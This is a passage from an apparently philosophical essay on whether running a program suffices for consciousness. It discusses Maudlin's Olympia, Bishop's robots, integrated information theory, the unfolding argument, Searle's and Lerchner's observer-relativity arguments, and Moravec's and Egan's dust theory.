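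Olympia now responds correctly whatever water is in the troughs. It is in the state that the arm's position stands for or, if a copy of Klara has taken over, in that copy's state. Maudlin doesn't allow states like "sitting on the table from 12:00 to 12:01", which would let even a motionless rock run a program, so he isn't repeating Putnam's trick. Olympia meets the usual counterfactual conditions for running the toothache program.

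By the first claim, Olympia has a toothache when it runs with the expected water. But on that run, the floats don't move, the chains hang slack and every copy of Klara stands still. The only activity is the arm moving along the row and releasing latches. The arm without the spare machinery has no experience, so by the supervenience thesis, Olympia has none either.

### A piece of metal that touches nothing

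Maudlin also considers smaller changes, in case attaching so much machinery alters the physical activity. Between two runs, we hang a thin piece of metal between the motionless gears of each spare Klara, without touching them. If a chain pulled out a wooden block, the gears would turn slightly and jam. The spare copies could no longer take over, so Olympia would no longer be running the program, and the functionalist has to say that the toothache has gone. Alternatively, the chains slowly rust until they are too weak to pull out a block. The functionalist has to say that the toothache stops at that point, although no chain moves on the run before or the run after.

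A functionalist could say that if the counterfactuals differ, the physical activity must differ too. Maudlin answers with the example of a pinball machine. If we remove some pins that the ball doesn't touch, a different shot would go somewhere else, but this ball still follows the same path for the same reasons.

The same question arises about people. Suppose researchers record every neuron in someone's brain during two periods and find exactly the same firings. Between the two periods, someone cuts a connection that plays no part in either. According to Maudlin, a computationalist has to take seriously the possibility that the person was conscious during the first period but not the second.

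This is very hard to believe, but the piece of metal and the cut connection are real, physical things. On the counterfactual view, experience depends on more than what is *active*, as some mental properties clearly do. For example, someone who can speak French still has that ability while asleep. Maudlin grants that intelligence is more like this ability than a toothache is, but he still thinks it would be odd if moving the metal a few centimetres turned an intelligent solution to a problem into a stupid one.

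*Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* cites Colin Klein's point that anaesthetics presumably work by stopping brain activity that would otherwise have happened, not by disabling neurons that weren't going to fire anyway. This fits Maudlin's view, but it is weak evidence, because anaesthetics affect the active processes too. The paper also cites Fekete and Edelman's point that if experience does depend on what a system could have done, someone needs to explain how.

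### Taking a robot apart

In 2002, Bishop made a similar argument using robots instead of water and clockwork. In the thought experiment, a robot, R1, runs whatever program Chalmers thinks is enough for consciousness. It looks at a red square and keeps reporting the colour. A second robot, R2, goes through the same computational states, but gets them from an ordinary physical object by Putnam's method. On the counterfactual view, R1 sees red but R2 sees nothing.

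Bishop now edits R1. One at a time, he deletes branches that its program didn't take, such as the instructions for what to do if the square turned blue. The square stays red, so R1 behaves just as before. He repeats this until R1 can follow only a single path, like R2. If R1 was conscious and R2 isn't, R1's experience must have faded or stopped somewhere along the way, but each edit removed only instructions that were never going to run. Bishop concludes that the deletions make no difference and that R1 and R2 have the same experiences. So if a program can make a robot conscious, any ordinary object is conscious too. In a later paper in *Minds and Machines*, Bishop writes that computationalism implies that "disembodied minds lurk everywhere".

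Bishop modelled this on an argument by Chalmers, which replaces neurons one by one, as Lanier's opening step does. Chalmers thinks it is implausible that the person's experience would fade while they went on sincerely reporting that everything looked as bright as ever. But Chalmers's person keeps all their abilities, whereas Bishop's robot loses some at every step, until it can report only a red square. It would be less surprising if such a robot went on saying "red" after it had stopped seeing anything.

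Chalmers objected that R1 is sensitive to its input, whereas R2 merely acts "like a clockwork toy". In reply, Bishop imagines cutting the link between R1's camera and the memory that holds its picture, so that the memory always holds a picture of a red square and R1 reports one whatever is in front of it. R1's program and data are the same as when it sees a real red square, so Bishop thinks its experience should be the same too.

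That may be true, but the broken robot, R1, is still sensitive to the picture in its memory. If someone changed that picture to a blue square, R1 would say "blue". R1 is like the paralysed person whose eyes don't work but whose visual cortex would respond to stimulation. R2 has lost this inner sensitivity as well, so the broken-camera case doesn't show that R2 sees red.

Bishop's last step, from the edited R1 to Putnam's rock, is also larger than it appears, because the two differ causally. With its unused branches removed, R1 is still a computer in which one state produces the next, whereas the rock's states are connected to the program only by the mapping. Mallah describes Bishop's argument as replacing parts one by one with others that have the right physical activity but the wrong causal relationships, but deleting an unused branch doesn't replace anything with such a part. So someone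 who holds the causal view can accept that the edited R1 sees red and deny that a rock does.

The argument is still a problem for the counterfactual view, and the talk *Counterfactual computational vehicles of consciousness* presents it as a dilemma. If we define computation loosely, it is too observer-relative to explain consciousness, but if we define it by real causal organisation, we have to include states that the system never enters in our explanation.

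### Is Olympia really running the program?

In a footnote to his 1996 paper, Chalmers calls Maudlin's questions very interesting but doesn't answer them, saying that the argument needs an in-depth treatment of its own. His definition of implementation relies on counterfactual conditions, so he can't simply drop them.

His requirement that each part of a computation have its own physical region doesn't seem to exclude machines like Olympia, whose troughs each have their own region. In a machine with artificial neurons, we could replace each neuron with a player that produces its recorded signals, and put spare neurons beside it to take over if an unexpected signal arrives. Every neuron would have its own region, and the spares would do nothing on the recorded run.

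Requiring a uniform causal mechanism beneath each rule, as he suggests, would help more. Olympia doesn't meet this requirement, because an arm produces the changes on one run and clockwork produces them on all the others. Olympia therefore wouldn't be running the program, and we wouldn't have to say that it has a toothache.

But the same problem arises for Klara. On any one run, some of Klara's gears probably won't turn. If we hang the piece of metal between those gears, Klara no longer has the full program, although everything on this run happens as before. This is a clockwork version of Bishop's robot, and the requirement of a uniform mechanism doesn't settle whether Klara's toothache would stop.

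Eric Barnes replied to Maudlin in 1991 in "The Causal History of Computational Activity." Klara fills a trough partly because of the water in earlier troughs. Olympia's arm fills the same trough because the builder arranged for it to. If a machine computes only when its data help cause what it does next, the arm isn't computing, whether or not spare machinery is attached to the floats.

The water in Olympia isn't completely idle, however. When the arm releases the latch at a full trough, the water holds the float up. Without the water, the float would drop and a copy of Klara would take over. But the water only prevents an interruption, which is different from taking part in the computation.

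This reply seems right about Olympia, but a functionalist who accepts it has moved from the counterfactual view to the causal view. On the causal view, experience depends on how the data actually affected the machine, so Klara's unused gears don't matter. Maudlin would not object, since he thinks a functionalist who cares about causal roles should say that idle machinery makes no difference. He argues against the claim that having the right program is enough for consciousness, but leaves open whether brains made of silicon or water pipes could be conscious.

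### Only the parts in use

The other option is to change what we mean by running a program. Hardcastle, in *Conscious Computations*, argues that Maudlin misunderstands the difference between an algorithm and the computations a machine actually performs. An algorithm covers every possible input, but a machine performs only some of the algorithm's computations on any one run. If experience depends on the computations performed, a theory of consciousness might not require the rest of the algorithm to be present.

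Klein developed a version of this idea in a 2008 paper on what he calls the superfluous structure problem. He bases computation on dispositions, such as a sugar cube's disposition to dissolve in water. A cube can dissolve in your tea even if it would not have dissolved in coffee. Similarly, Klein holds that a system can run a program on some inputs without having the machinery for all the others. On this view, Olympia's extra copies of Klara are irrelevant, and adding a piece of metal to them doesn't affect whether Olympia runs the program.

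Kanai and Ma give a similar answer. They say that the parts that make a system's counterfactuals true must also be active in producing its present state. Their example is a machine with two memory cells, *x* and *y*, each holding a 0 or a 1. At every step, *x* takes the old value of *y*, and *y* takes the old value of *x* combined with an input *u* by exclusive-or:

*x*(next) = *y*, *y*(next) = *x* ⊕ *u*

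The machine reads and writes both cells at every step. If someone had changed *y*, later values would have been different, but *y* is also part of what is producing the values now. Olympia's spare machinery isn't. (They actually say that Olympia's *arm* is idle, which must be a slip, because the arm is the one part that does anything.)

This works well for large pieces of spare machinery, but the problem recurs on a smaller scale. Suppose the input *u* is 0 throughout a run. Combining a digit with 0 by exclusive-or leaves it unchanged, so a plain wire could replace the gate without affecting any value in either cell. The gate might also contain switches that are needed only when *u* is 1 and stay open for the entire run. Removing them need not change anything that happens on this run, but the gate would no longer compute exclusive-or.

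If we count the gate as one active part, removing the switches might change the machine's experience, which would mean that idle structure matters after all. If we count the switches as separate idle parts, we can remove them and do the same throughout the machine, leaving very little of its original program.

Removing everything that the run doesn't use needn't turn the machine into a recording, however. A wire that carries a signal from one cell to another is in use, since cutting it would stop the signal. Someone who holds the causal view can therefore keep those wires, which a recording doesn't have. This leaves a principled difference between the stripped machine and the rainstorm, but the difference is in what caused what, and it no longer depends on the machine having the full program.

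The causal view has its own problem with neurons that don't fire. Such a neuron can still carry information, as a 0 does in a computer. If only active parts contribute to an experience, we could remove every neuron that stays silent during the experience without changing it.

### Integrated information theory

Some neuroscientists deny this. According to integrated information theory (IIT), developed by Giulio Tononi and his colleagues, silent neurons contribute to experience as long as they *could* fire. IIT is a version of the physical view, so its proponents don't think the right program is enough for consciousness. But they agree with functionalists that inactive parts can make a difference, and so reject Maudlin's assumption that only activity matters.

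IIT measures consciousness by a quantity called Φ (phi). Roughly, we first work out how a system's present state constrains its previous and next states. We then imagine cutting the system in two, by replacing the influence that passes across the cut with random noise, and see how much of that constraint we lose. Φ is the smallest loss that any such cut causes. If some cut causes no loss, Φ is 0 and the system as a whole isn't conscious.

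A feedforward network, in which signals travel only from earlier units to later ones, always has a Φ of 0. The later units never affect the earlier ones, so we lose nothing by blocking influence in that direction. When overlapping systems have a positive Φ, or one system has it at several scales, only the one with the highest Φ is conscious. Lanier's combination of a brain and a plate of noodles therefore doesn't have a separate mind, because we could separate the noodles from the brain with hardly any loss.

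*Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* reproduces an illustration from the IIT literature. Three small devices each have three on-off units, and each gives an output after counting eight input signals. They go through the same cycle of eight overall states, so they are the same finite-state automaton, but their units are connected differently. Two of the devices form integrated wholes, one with a much richer structure than the other, while the third splits into two smaller systems and has a Φ of 0 as a whole. If IIT is right, knowing which automaton a device implements doesn't tell us whether or how it is conscious.

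This is why supporters of IIT usually deny that a simulated brain would be conscious. Chalmers has asked why it wouldn't be, since IIT requires us to consider every level of description and a computer can implement a network with a high Φ. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* answers that Φ stays low at every level because all the influences pass through components such as a serial processor. Under IIT, a machine whose physical circuits had the right feedback could be conscious. A storm or an asteroid swarm might also have some Φ, but this would depend on how its parts affect each other, and a new mapping couldn't change it.

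Kanai and Ma suspect that treating the hardware components as the basic units already imposes an outside point of view. They think a combination of components might sometimes be a better unit. They also don't assume that a system can be conscious at only one scale. If it can be conscious at several, a simulation might have a mind at the level of its simulated neurons, whether or not it has one at the level of the chips.

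### Removing the loops

In 2019, Adrien Doerig, Aaron Schurger, Kathryn Hess and Michael Herzog published the unfolding argument against IIT and similar theories. Any network with feedback can be "unfolded" into a feedforward network that gives the same outputs for the same inputs, at least for a limited time. Kanai and Ma's two-cell machine is a simple example. Here is what it does if both cells start at 0 and the value of *x* is the output:

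| Step | Input *u* | *x* (output) | *y* | Output if someone holds *y* at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | – | 0 | 1 | 1 |

We unfold the machine by building ten separate units, an *x* and a *y* for each of the five steps. Each unit gets its value once, from the units for the previous step and the input, and no unit feeds back to an earlier step. For every series of inputs of this length, the outputs are the same as the original machine's. A thousand steps would take two thousand units, but we don't need to know the inputs in advance.

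Unfolding a network that controls a person's speech would produce a new network that answers every question as the original would, including questions about what it was experiencing. Its Φ would be 0, so according to IIT it would have no experience. Doerig and his colleagues argue that no experiment based on what subjects say or do could confirm this, and that theories that base consciousness on causal structure are therefore either false or outside science.

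Kanai and Ma reply that the two networks are equivalent only in their inputs and outputs. In the original, we can hold *y* at 1 by interfering with one cell, which gives the outputs in the last column. In the unfolded version, we'd have to interfere with a separate unit for each step. So we can tell the two networks apart by intervening inside them. This is correct, but such experiments can't show which network is conscious, and Kanai and Ma leave open whether a lasting component like *y* matters to consciousness.

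A supporter of IIT can also reply that we can test the theory on human beings, whose reports we already have reason to trust, and then apply it to stranger systems. Scientists do the same with other theories when they draw conclusions about places where nobody can take measurements. But two theories might agree about every human being and disagree about unfolded networks, and then we'd have to choose between them on other grounds, such as simplicity.

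The unfolding argument is a problem for other theories besides IIT. Block's lookup table would give the same reports as a person, so anyone who denies that it has a human mind is relying on something its reports can't reveal. That includes Chalmers, who thinks internal organisation matters. Maudlin's cut connection raises the same problem. If the same neurons fire in the same pattern with or without the connection, the person will say the same things, so asking them can't tell us whether the cut made a difference.

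## Could consciousness rest on something that depends on an interpreter?

In the meteor-shower version of his story, Lanier concluded that computers exist only because somebody interprets them. Searle had already turned a similar thought into an argument against computational theories of the mind. Functionalists can't answer it just by finding a definition of implementation that excludes storms and walls, because it doesn't depend on storms running anybody's program. Applied to consciousness, the argument goes:

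1. What a system computes depends on how someone interprets it.
2. Whether a system is conscious doesn't depend on how anyone interprets it.
3. So what a system computes can't be what makes it conscious.

Suppose a machine were in pain because it was running a certain program. If the first premise is true, someone could stop the pain just by thinking about the machine differently, which the second premise rules out.

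The second premise is hard to deny. If Ann were conscious only because Bob interpreted her, and interpreting takes a mind, Bob would need an interpreter too, and so on. Having Ann and Bob interpret each other wouldn't help, because neither could start until the other had. Functionalists who reply to the argument usually grant this premise and attack the first.

### Two readings of one machine

The observer-relativity argument could work with one machine and two readings, whereas the triviality argument requires a mapping from nearly every object to nearly every program. A machine might run a mind's program under one set of labels and a payroll program under another. If nothing about the machine favours either set, and it can be running only one of the programs, then an interpreter has to decide which.

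But the machine may be running both programs at once. In that case it has a mind even while the accountants are using it for payroll. So the two readings help the argument only if the machine runs no program independently of a reading. Searle believes this, and on his view the program a machine runs would depend on us even if only one reading were possible.

### Symbols and chairs

Searle used the Chinese Room to argue that following rules for symbols isn't enough for understanding them. He took for granted that a computer really does handle symbols, but he withdraws this assumption in his 1990 address. He uses "syntax" to mean the formal side of a program, such as which states are 0s, which are 1s and how one turns into the other. He argues that physics describes masses and voltages, but nothing is a 0 because of its physics: "Computational states are not discovered within the physics, they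 are assigned to the physics."

In the address, Searle argued against the claim that the brain is a digital computer. He thought his Chinese Room argument had already refuted the claim that the mind is a program.

Searle accepts that scientists could discover a pattern of events in his brain with the same structure as a run of vi, the text editor on his computer, but he denies that they would have discovered a computation. Similarly, we might find objects in nature shaped like chairs, but they would function as chairs only if somebody sat on them or regarded them as seats.

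A functionalist can use this concession. A chair-shaped boulder will hold your weight whatever anyone thinks of it. If the pattern in the brain, including how its parts would respond if we changed them, is likewise there to be discovered, she can say that consciousness depends on that pattern and let Searle keep the word "computation" for patterns that somebody uses. Searle anticipates a similar reply, which treats 0 and 1 as shorthand for physical states and the transitions between them. He answers that a physical state is a computational state only relative to a role that someone assigns to it, but this restates his view without adding a reason for it.

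He has a better reply, which is that the pattern has no causal powers of its own, because neurons cause whatever happens in a brain. A word processor simulates a typewriter, but nobody concludes that typewriters work by running word processors, so a shared pattern doesn't explain how either machine works. This is true of the pattern they share, which is roughly that pressing a key produces a letter. But a functionalist cares about how a system's parts affect one another, and the parts of these two machines do that very differently. She also doesn't need the pattern to be an extra cause alongside the neurons. An arch can hold up a bridge because of how its stones are arranged, even though the arrangement isn't a force in addition to their weight.

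### Who is the brain's user?

A laptop has a user who can treat its voltages as 0s and 1s. Searle asks who does this for a brain. The neuroscientist David Marr described vision as a process that turns a flat image on the retina into a three-dimensional description of the scene. If a description needs a reader, there must be a homunculus, or little person, inside the head to read it, and we then have to explain how the homunculus sees.

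Dennett answered by dividing the homunculus's job among stupider and stupider homunculi. In Searle's illustration, a machine multiplies six by eight by repeated addition. It adds by converting the numbers to binary and following simple rules, and at the lowest level the only jobs left are printing a zero and erasing a one. A switch can do that, so no homunculus remains. Searle objects that the switch only changes a voltage, and someone outside the machine still has to interpret that change as going from 0 to 1.

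Consciousness can't rest on an interpreter outside the head either, since people had toothaches long before anyone thought of assigning 0s and 1s to neurons. Searle concludes that brains don't compute in their own right, any more than a nail computes how far to go into a board when a hammer hits it.

Marr's description may not need an interpreter, however. One part of the brain might represent the position of a cup, and another might use that representation to move a hand towards it. The second part has to respond to the first in the right way, but it doesn't have to understand anything. If brains compute in this sense without an interpreter, the first premise is false.

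### Lerchner's mapmaker

Lerchner (2026) takes the argument further in *The Abstraction Fallacy*, claiming that computation can't produce consciousness because it presupposes a conscious being. He works at Google DeepMind, though PPC Land's *Google DeepMind researcher argues AI can never be conscious* (2026) reports that he doesn't present his findings as his employer's views.

Lerchner begins with the usual definition of implementation, in which a mapping links physical states to abstract ones, and asks where the states and the mapping exist. The physical states are in the machine. The abstract states are concepts, such as "red" or "pain", and in his view concepts exist only in someone who has formed them from experience. To form the concept of red, a creature has to see many red things and filter out their other differences. The mapping is also in this creature's mind, so Lerchner calls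 the creature the mapmaker.

He distinguishes discretisation from alphabetisation, which an engineer might confuse. Discretisation is what happens when a transistor settles at 5 volts, which it can do by itself. Alphabetisation is counting this voltage, and all the slightly different physical conditions that go with it, as the symbol "1", which only a mapmaker can do.

In his musical example, as *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* relates it, one person can read a single history of voltages as Beethoven's Fifth Symphony, another as the same music backwards and upside down, and a third as stock-market prices. Nothing in the voltages makes any of these the correct reading.

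Lerchner infers that physics explains experience, experience explains concepts, and concepts explain computation. On this view, expecting a program to produce experience is like expecting a map to produce the person who drew it. A computer could simulate a conscious brain without producing experience, just as it can simulate photosynthesis without making glucose.

This example assumes that consciousness is more like glucose than like arithmetic, which a simulated calculator really does perform. In *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism*, Shuqin Ma and Ryota Kanai reply that making glucose requires certain chemicals, and the question at issue is whether consciousness does too.

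Lerchner's argument seems weakest in claiming that abstract states are concepts. The automaton with the rules 0 → 1 and 1 → 0 has two states, but "0" is only a position in a structure and needn't stand for anything that anybody has experienced. The musical example shows that an interpreter decides what the voltages are *about*, which most functionalists could accept. Reading the music upside down only changes which voltage stands for which note. Playing it backwards is different, because a listener has to start with the last voltage, and a computation run in the opposite order would usually be a different computation.

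Lerchner also argues that a logic gate switches because a voltage crosses a threshold, not because it hurts, and that it would switch whatever the symbols meant. But a neuron also fires when its voltage crosses a threshold. Lerchner would say that in a living brain the physical process *is* the experience, so the experience can cause someone to say "ouch". A functionalist can say the same about the organised activity of a computer, so the example doesn't favour either side.

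### His replies to critics

One objection is that computers form categories without any experience. A clustering program can sort thousands of pictures into groups without being told which ones are red. Lerchner replies that such a group is only a dense region in a space of numbers, and that it isn't a concept of red unless the system has the experience that the pictures have in common. This is a fair point if having a concept requires experience. But the program has still divided its inputs into a finite number of groups, and its later steps depend on which group a picture is in.

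Critics might also accuse him of putting a homunculus in the brain to read its symbols. He answers that the mapmaker is the whole organism, whose metabolism filters a continuous environment into separate states without the organism deciding where to draw the lines. That avoids the homunculus but creates a problem for the rest of his argument. If an organism's physical make-up can divide the world into distinct states without an interpreter, then physics can supply such divisions after all, and he needs another reason to deny that a machine's make-up could do so. He can say that the organism has experiences and the machine doesn't, but the argument was supposed to establish that.

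Another common suggestion is to connect the program to the world through cameras and motors. Bishop and Nasuto (2026), in *From Maps to Metabolism*, endorse his reply that the program would still handle only symbols, however good the robot's sensors are, because a converter calibrated by an engineer first turns the camera's continuous voltages into numbers. Ma and Kanai point out that nerves divide up continuous signals too, since a neuron either fires or doesn't. They admit that the parallel is limited, because he objects to alphabetisation, not discretisation. He would have to show that the robot's converter alphabetises, even though it works the same way after its engineer has died.

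According to Bishop and Nasuto, a critic named Seraphina has called Lerchner's argument circular. They reply that it is people who take computation to be enough for consciousness who argue in a circle, because they use this assumption to decide which machines are conscious and then treat those machines as evidence for it. Some functionalists may do this, but that wouldn't make Lerchner's argument any less circular.

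Lerchner says he isn't claiming that only living things can be conscious. If an artificial system were ever conscious, he says, it would be because of its "specific physical constitution" and never because of its program. This fits awkwardly with his description of the mapmaker as a living, metabolising organism. The two are compatible if metabolism is only how the physical requirement happens to be met on Earth, but then he hasn't said what the requirement is, so we can't tell which machines would meet it.

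### Choosing a description and making it true

Chalmers accepts that computational descriptions are observer-relative in a weak sense. Almost any system implements several automata, and we choose which of them to talk about according to our purposes. But whether the system implements the one we choose doesn't depend on us.

He can say the same about the mapping. His definition requires that a suitable mapping exist, not that anyone have it in mind, just as everybody had a biological mother before anyone drew a family tree.

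Chalmers suggests that if one machine implements two automata that are each enough for a mind, we attribute the mental properties to a pair made up of the system and an automaton. This makes minds relative to automata rather than to observers. He uses the same idea to answer the Chinese Room. The man's brain implements one automaton, and the marks on his slips of paper implement another as he follows the rules. So the man's failure to understand Chinese doesn't show that there is no understanding in the room.

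This is a good answer to the argument from two readings, provided Chalmers's conditions on implementation are strict enough. If they allowed every mapping, minds would be everywhere, though they would still not depend on an interpreter.

### Names and organisation

Ma and Kanai agree with Searle and Lerchner that symbols that somebody assigns can't be the basis of consciousness. They distinguish assigning symbols, which they call *interpretation*, from *implementation*, which concerns how a system's own parts affect its later states. For example, a voltage opens a gate whether or not an engineer calls it "1". They propose two criteria that any computational property must meet for consciousness to depend on it.

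The first criterion is that the property must survive any change of names that leaves the system's workings as they are. A triangle on a graph, for example, keeps its angles if we swap the two axes. A gate whose output is high only when both inputs are high computes AND if we call the high voltage 1, but OR if we call the low voltage 1. "Computes AND" therefore fails the criterion, so no experience could depend on it. The relation between the input and output voltages meets the criterion because it is the same under either naming.

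The second criterion is that the system's parts must constrain one another, and that this must show up when we interfere with them. One of the examples in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* is a Hopfield network, which settles into stable patterns and corrects small errors in them. We can build a tiny one from three cells that each hold a 0 or a 1. From time to time a cell checks the other two, and if they agree with each other it copies them. The network rests at 000 or 111. Compare it with a recording made while it was resting at 111:

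| What we do at 111 | Where the network settles | What the recording shows next |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 111 | 111 |
| Change one cell to 0 | 111 | 111 |
| Change two cells to 0 | 000 | 111 |

The recording appears to correct errors until we change two cells. Renaming the cells, or swapping 0 and 1 everywhere, doesn't affect this.

A bimetallic strip meets the first criterion because it bends reliably when heated. It fails the second because, described simply, it has only one variable, so it has no parts that constrain each other. A rainstorm under Lanier's mapping fails both, since the program disappears if we change the key and the storm wouldn't respond as the program requires.

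Ma and Kanai present the criteria as necessary but not sufficient. The three-cell network meets them, and nobody thinks it has feelings. An ordinary chatbot is a less clear case. Its internal activity is organised while it produces a word, but most of that activity doesn't last, and mainly the text of the conversation carries over. Ma and Kanai conclude that the chatbot fails the second criterion from one session to the next, however complicated each step is.

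### Does the interpreter come back?

To apply these criteria, a scientist has to decide what the system's parts are. Lerchner argues that this already requires a mapmaker, because anyone who identifies a physical state as a "readout" or a "hidden state" has given it a label. Ma and Kanai reply by distinguishing three choices.

| Choice | Example | Can an experiment show that it's wrong? |
|---|---|---|
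| Labels | Calling a high voltage 1 or 0 | No |
| Boundary, variables and ways of interfering | Describing a brain area by firing rates or by membrane voltages | Yes, if the effects it predicts don't occur |
| Grain, or level of detail | Treating neurons singly or in groups | A measure of the system's behaviour fixes it, once we've made the second choice |

They accept that people, not the system, make the second choice. But an experiment can show that this choice is mistaken, whereas no experiment could refute a choice of labels for the cells. If someone says that the first cell in our network depends only on the second, we can prove her wrong by changing the third.

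This is a good answer to the charge that variables are just labels, but it's less helpful when two choices of variables are both right. Shagrir's three-level gate computes AND under one grouping of its voltages and OR under the other, and both groupings correctly predict what the gate will do.

The measure that fixes the grain might settle this. Ma and Kanai mention one such measure, effective information. To calculate it, we set a system to each of its possible states equally often and work out how many bits of information its state gives about what happens next. For a gate that always gives the same output for the same inputs, this is just a measure of how varied its outputs are. Shagrir's gate has nine possible pairs of inputs, of which one gives a low output, one a high output and seven a middle output, so its effective information is about 0.99 bits. Under either two-level grouping,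 one pair of inputs out of four gives a different output from the rest, and the figure is about 0.81 bits. Effective information is therefore higher for the three-level description, and the calculation doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. If we had to use two levels, AND and OR would tie.

The best grain may differ depending on the measure used. Integrated information theory has its own measure, and Ma and Kanai concede that the choice of measure depends on what one takes consciousness to be. They think experiments on people can help decide, because rival theories make different predictions about which brain activity accompanies experience.

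Someone still has to choose a theory, but the facts don't depend on that choice. Astronomers once had to choose between theories of what makes the Sun shine, and the Sun shone the same way whichever they chose. If there is a law connecting consciousness with organisation at a certain grain, we may not know which grain. If there is no such law, a functionalist can follow Chalmers and accept that each suitable organisation has its own mind. Both answers have drawbacks, but neither makes consciousness depend on an interpreter.

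A theory whose variables come from a modeller is a harder case. According to Beautiful Loop, a recent theory of consciousness that Lerchner criticises by name, a conscious system keeps updating its beliefs about the world and shares information about them among its parts. In a computer running such a model, the voltages change in the same way whatever we call them. But the theory is about beliefs, so its supporters have to show that grouping voltages into beliefs reflects how the machine works and not just what the modeller found convenient. Ma and Kanai leave this open. Under this theory, consciousness might depend on an interpreter after all, but only in machines that fail this test.

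### Does every kind need a mapmaker?

Both sides agree that labels depend on an interpreter and that consciousness doesn't. They disagree about Searle's first premise, specifically about whether a system's causal organisation also depends on an interpreter. Ma and Kanai say that Searle's argument needs this to be true and that nobody has shown that it is. They also admit that some readers will want to reserve the word "computation" for symbols that people interpret. On that definition, Searle's first premise is automatically true, but a functionalist can drop the word and keep her theory.

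Bishop and Nasuto try to supply the further claim. They argue that if a brain and a computer can have the same organisation, the organisation can't be identical to either of them, so it must be an abstract type to which both belong. Somebody then has to decide which systems belong to it. Careful work on mechanisms narrows the type, but it remains a type. They add that evolution doesn't settle which computation a brain performs, because it favours mechanisms that help an animal survive, and the same mechanism can fit incompatible computational descriptions.

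Their example of such descriptions is again the AND/OR gate. In a footnote they accept that fewer computations fit a system as it becomes more complicated, but maintain that what it computes will always depend on a choice of logic values. The argument from two readings works as long as a few readings remain. But if the remaining readings differ only in which voltage we call 1, they describe the same organisation with different labels, and Ma and Kanai's first criterion ignores that kind of difference.

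The argument about types would also rule out life as the basis of consciousness. Bishop and Nasuto think consciousness depends on metabolism, in which a living system continually produces and maintains its own parts. Bacteria and whales both have a metabolism, despite having different cells and many different molecules, so metabolism is also an abstract type. If every type needs a mapmaker, then whether something is alive depends on an interpreter, and by the second premise life can't be what makes it conscious.

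They could avoid this by requiring physical identity, which is their test for telling a real storm from a simulated one. But no two brains are physically identical, and even a single brain changes within hours. Some differences must therefore not matter, and to say which ones, they would have to bring back a type.

Their other evidence is a robot that Nasuto and colleagues built with a culture of living rat neurons as its controller. The robot showed no sign of agency or understanding, and they infer that living tissue isn't enough without the metabolism of a whole animal. But the culture also lacked the organisation of a rat's brain, so a functionalist would have predicted the same result.

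Bishop and Nasuto describe metabolic organisation as a physical property that scientists can investigate, and they are surely right. Bacteria were producing their own parts for billions of years before there was anyone to classify them. But a functionalist can say the same about how neurons affect one another, so the disagreement is about which kind of organisation matters for consciousness. The observer-relativity argument can't settle that, because both kinds existed before anyone described them.

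## What follows if every such interpretation counts as a mind?

Bishop thinks the conclusion that minds are everywhere refutes computational functionalism, but the roboticist Hans Moravec accepts the conclusion. He published an essay on the subject in the magazine *Telepolis* in 1996, and the 1998 version gives his full reasoning.

### Moravec's playbook

*Simulation, Consciousness, Existence* (Moravec, 1998) begins with a simulated person in a simulated world. The person wouldn't notice whether the simulation ran quickly, slowly or with interruptions, or whether it stored its numbers in binary or in Roman numerals. Programmers usually keep their data easy to translate because they want to read the results, but a simulation that contains its own observer doesn't need anyone outside to read it.

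Moravec then argues that a process simulates a particular world if some way of decoding the process yields that world. A decoding that is impractical today might be practical tomorrow, and he sees no obvious place to draw a line, so he accepts every mathematically possible decoding. One of these is an enormous table that lists a view of the world for each state of the process. Such a table exists for any process, including the ticking of a clock. Even the clock is unnecessary, because someone could read the table like a book, at any speed.

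Moravec concludes from this that the simulated world never depended on the machine, whereas most people would conclude that the definition of simulation is too loose. Like Plato, he believes that mathematical objects exist whether or not anyone writes them down, and he thinks the same of minds. In his view, brains, robots and novels are all ways of looking at minds.

Moravec doesn't deny that the computation is all in the table. He compares the set of all interpretations to a library of every possible book, where you find a book by choosing its first letter, then its second, and so on. Finding a book this way takes as much effort as writing it, so the library is useless to a visitor. But a character in one of the books might still appreciate her own existence, and Moravec says that minds in a rock "make complete sense to themselves".

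Moravec (1999) defends this with a story in *Existence as Ascription*. An experimenter builds a conscious program and a translating box for talking to it, then dies in an accident that destroys the box but leaves the computer running. Years later, somebody builds a new box from his notes, and the program describes what it has been doing since. Moravec infers that the program was observing itself all along, and that if we allow one interpretation that no outside observer has discovered, we must allow them all.

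The story supports only the first half of this. The new box works because the computer really stored and processed the program's memories, and a second engineer with the same notes would hear the same account. If we attached a translating box to a rock, we would hear whatever account the builder had put in the box.

### Egan's dust

Greg Egan's science-fiction novel *Permutation City* (1994) is built around a similar idea. A character called Paul Durham runs a simulation of himself with its moments out of order. The simulation jumps ten seconds ahead, and then the computer works out the missing seconds backwards. The simulated Durham feels nothing unusual. If the arrangement of the moments in time and space makes no difference, they needn't be together in one computer. According to the novel's "dust theory", events scattered across the universe make up a mind if they can be ordered so that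 they form one.

In *The Dust Theory*, a set of answers to readers first posted in 2007, Egan concedes that Durham's experiment would almost certainly be impossible as described. To find the state of a simulated brain ten seconds ahead, a computer has to calculate the states in between. It could first calculate them in some obscure code and then produce the ordinary versions in reverse order. Egan also agrees that the experiment proves nothing, because the simulation's final state would be the same whatever order the computer used.

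Egan now takes the theory "not very seriously", though he hasn't heard a convincing refutation on purely logical grounds. Some readers have objected that the states of a mind must cause one another. He replies that, according to the theory, causality is nothing more than correlation between states.

This reply concedes too much about the dust. Suppose you toss two coins a thousand times and write down only the tosses on which they match. The coins on your list are perfectly correlated, but only because of how you made the list. Likewise, the events that supposedly form a mind are correlated only because we picked them to fit. A philosopher who thinks causality is just correlation would want to see the correlation in the cases we left out as well.

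### Why isn't the wall flickering?

Egan's own objection is that the world is much tidier than the dust theory would lead us to expect. Smith (2000) had made the same point in an email headed *Re: Permutation City*, after admitting that he was hoping for a disproof. In full, the argument goes:

1. If the dust theory is true, every possible continuation of your experience exists.
2. Nearly all of these continuations are disorderly.
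3. If they all count equally, you should expect disorder in the next moment.
4. The next moment comes, and it is orderly.
5. So either the theory is false or the continuations don't count equally.

For example, suppose you are looking at a wall of 100 tiles, each black or white. The wall could look 2^100 different ways a second from now, or about 1.3 × 10^30. If we call the result orderly when no more than two tiles have changed colour, only 5,051 of the possible walls qualify, which is about four in every 10^27. If all the continuations counted equally, the wall would be extremely unlikely to stay the same for even one second, but tiled walls usually stay the same for years.

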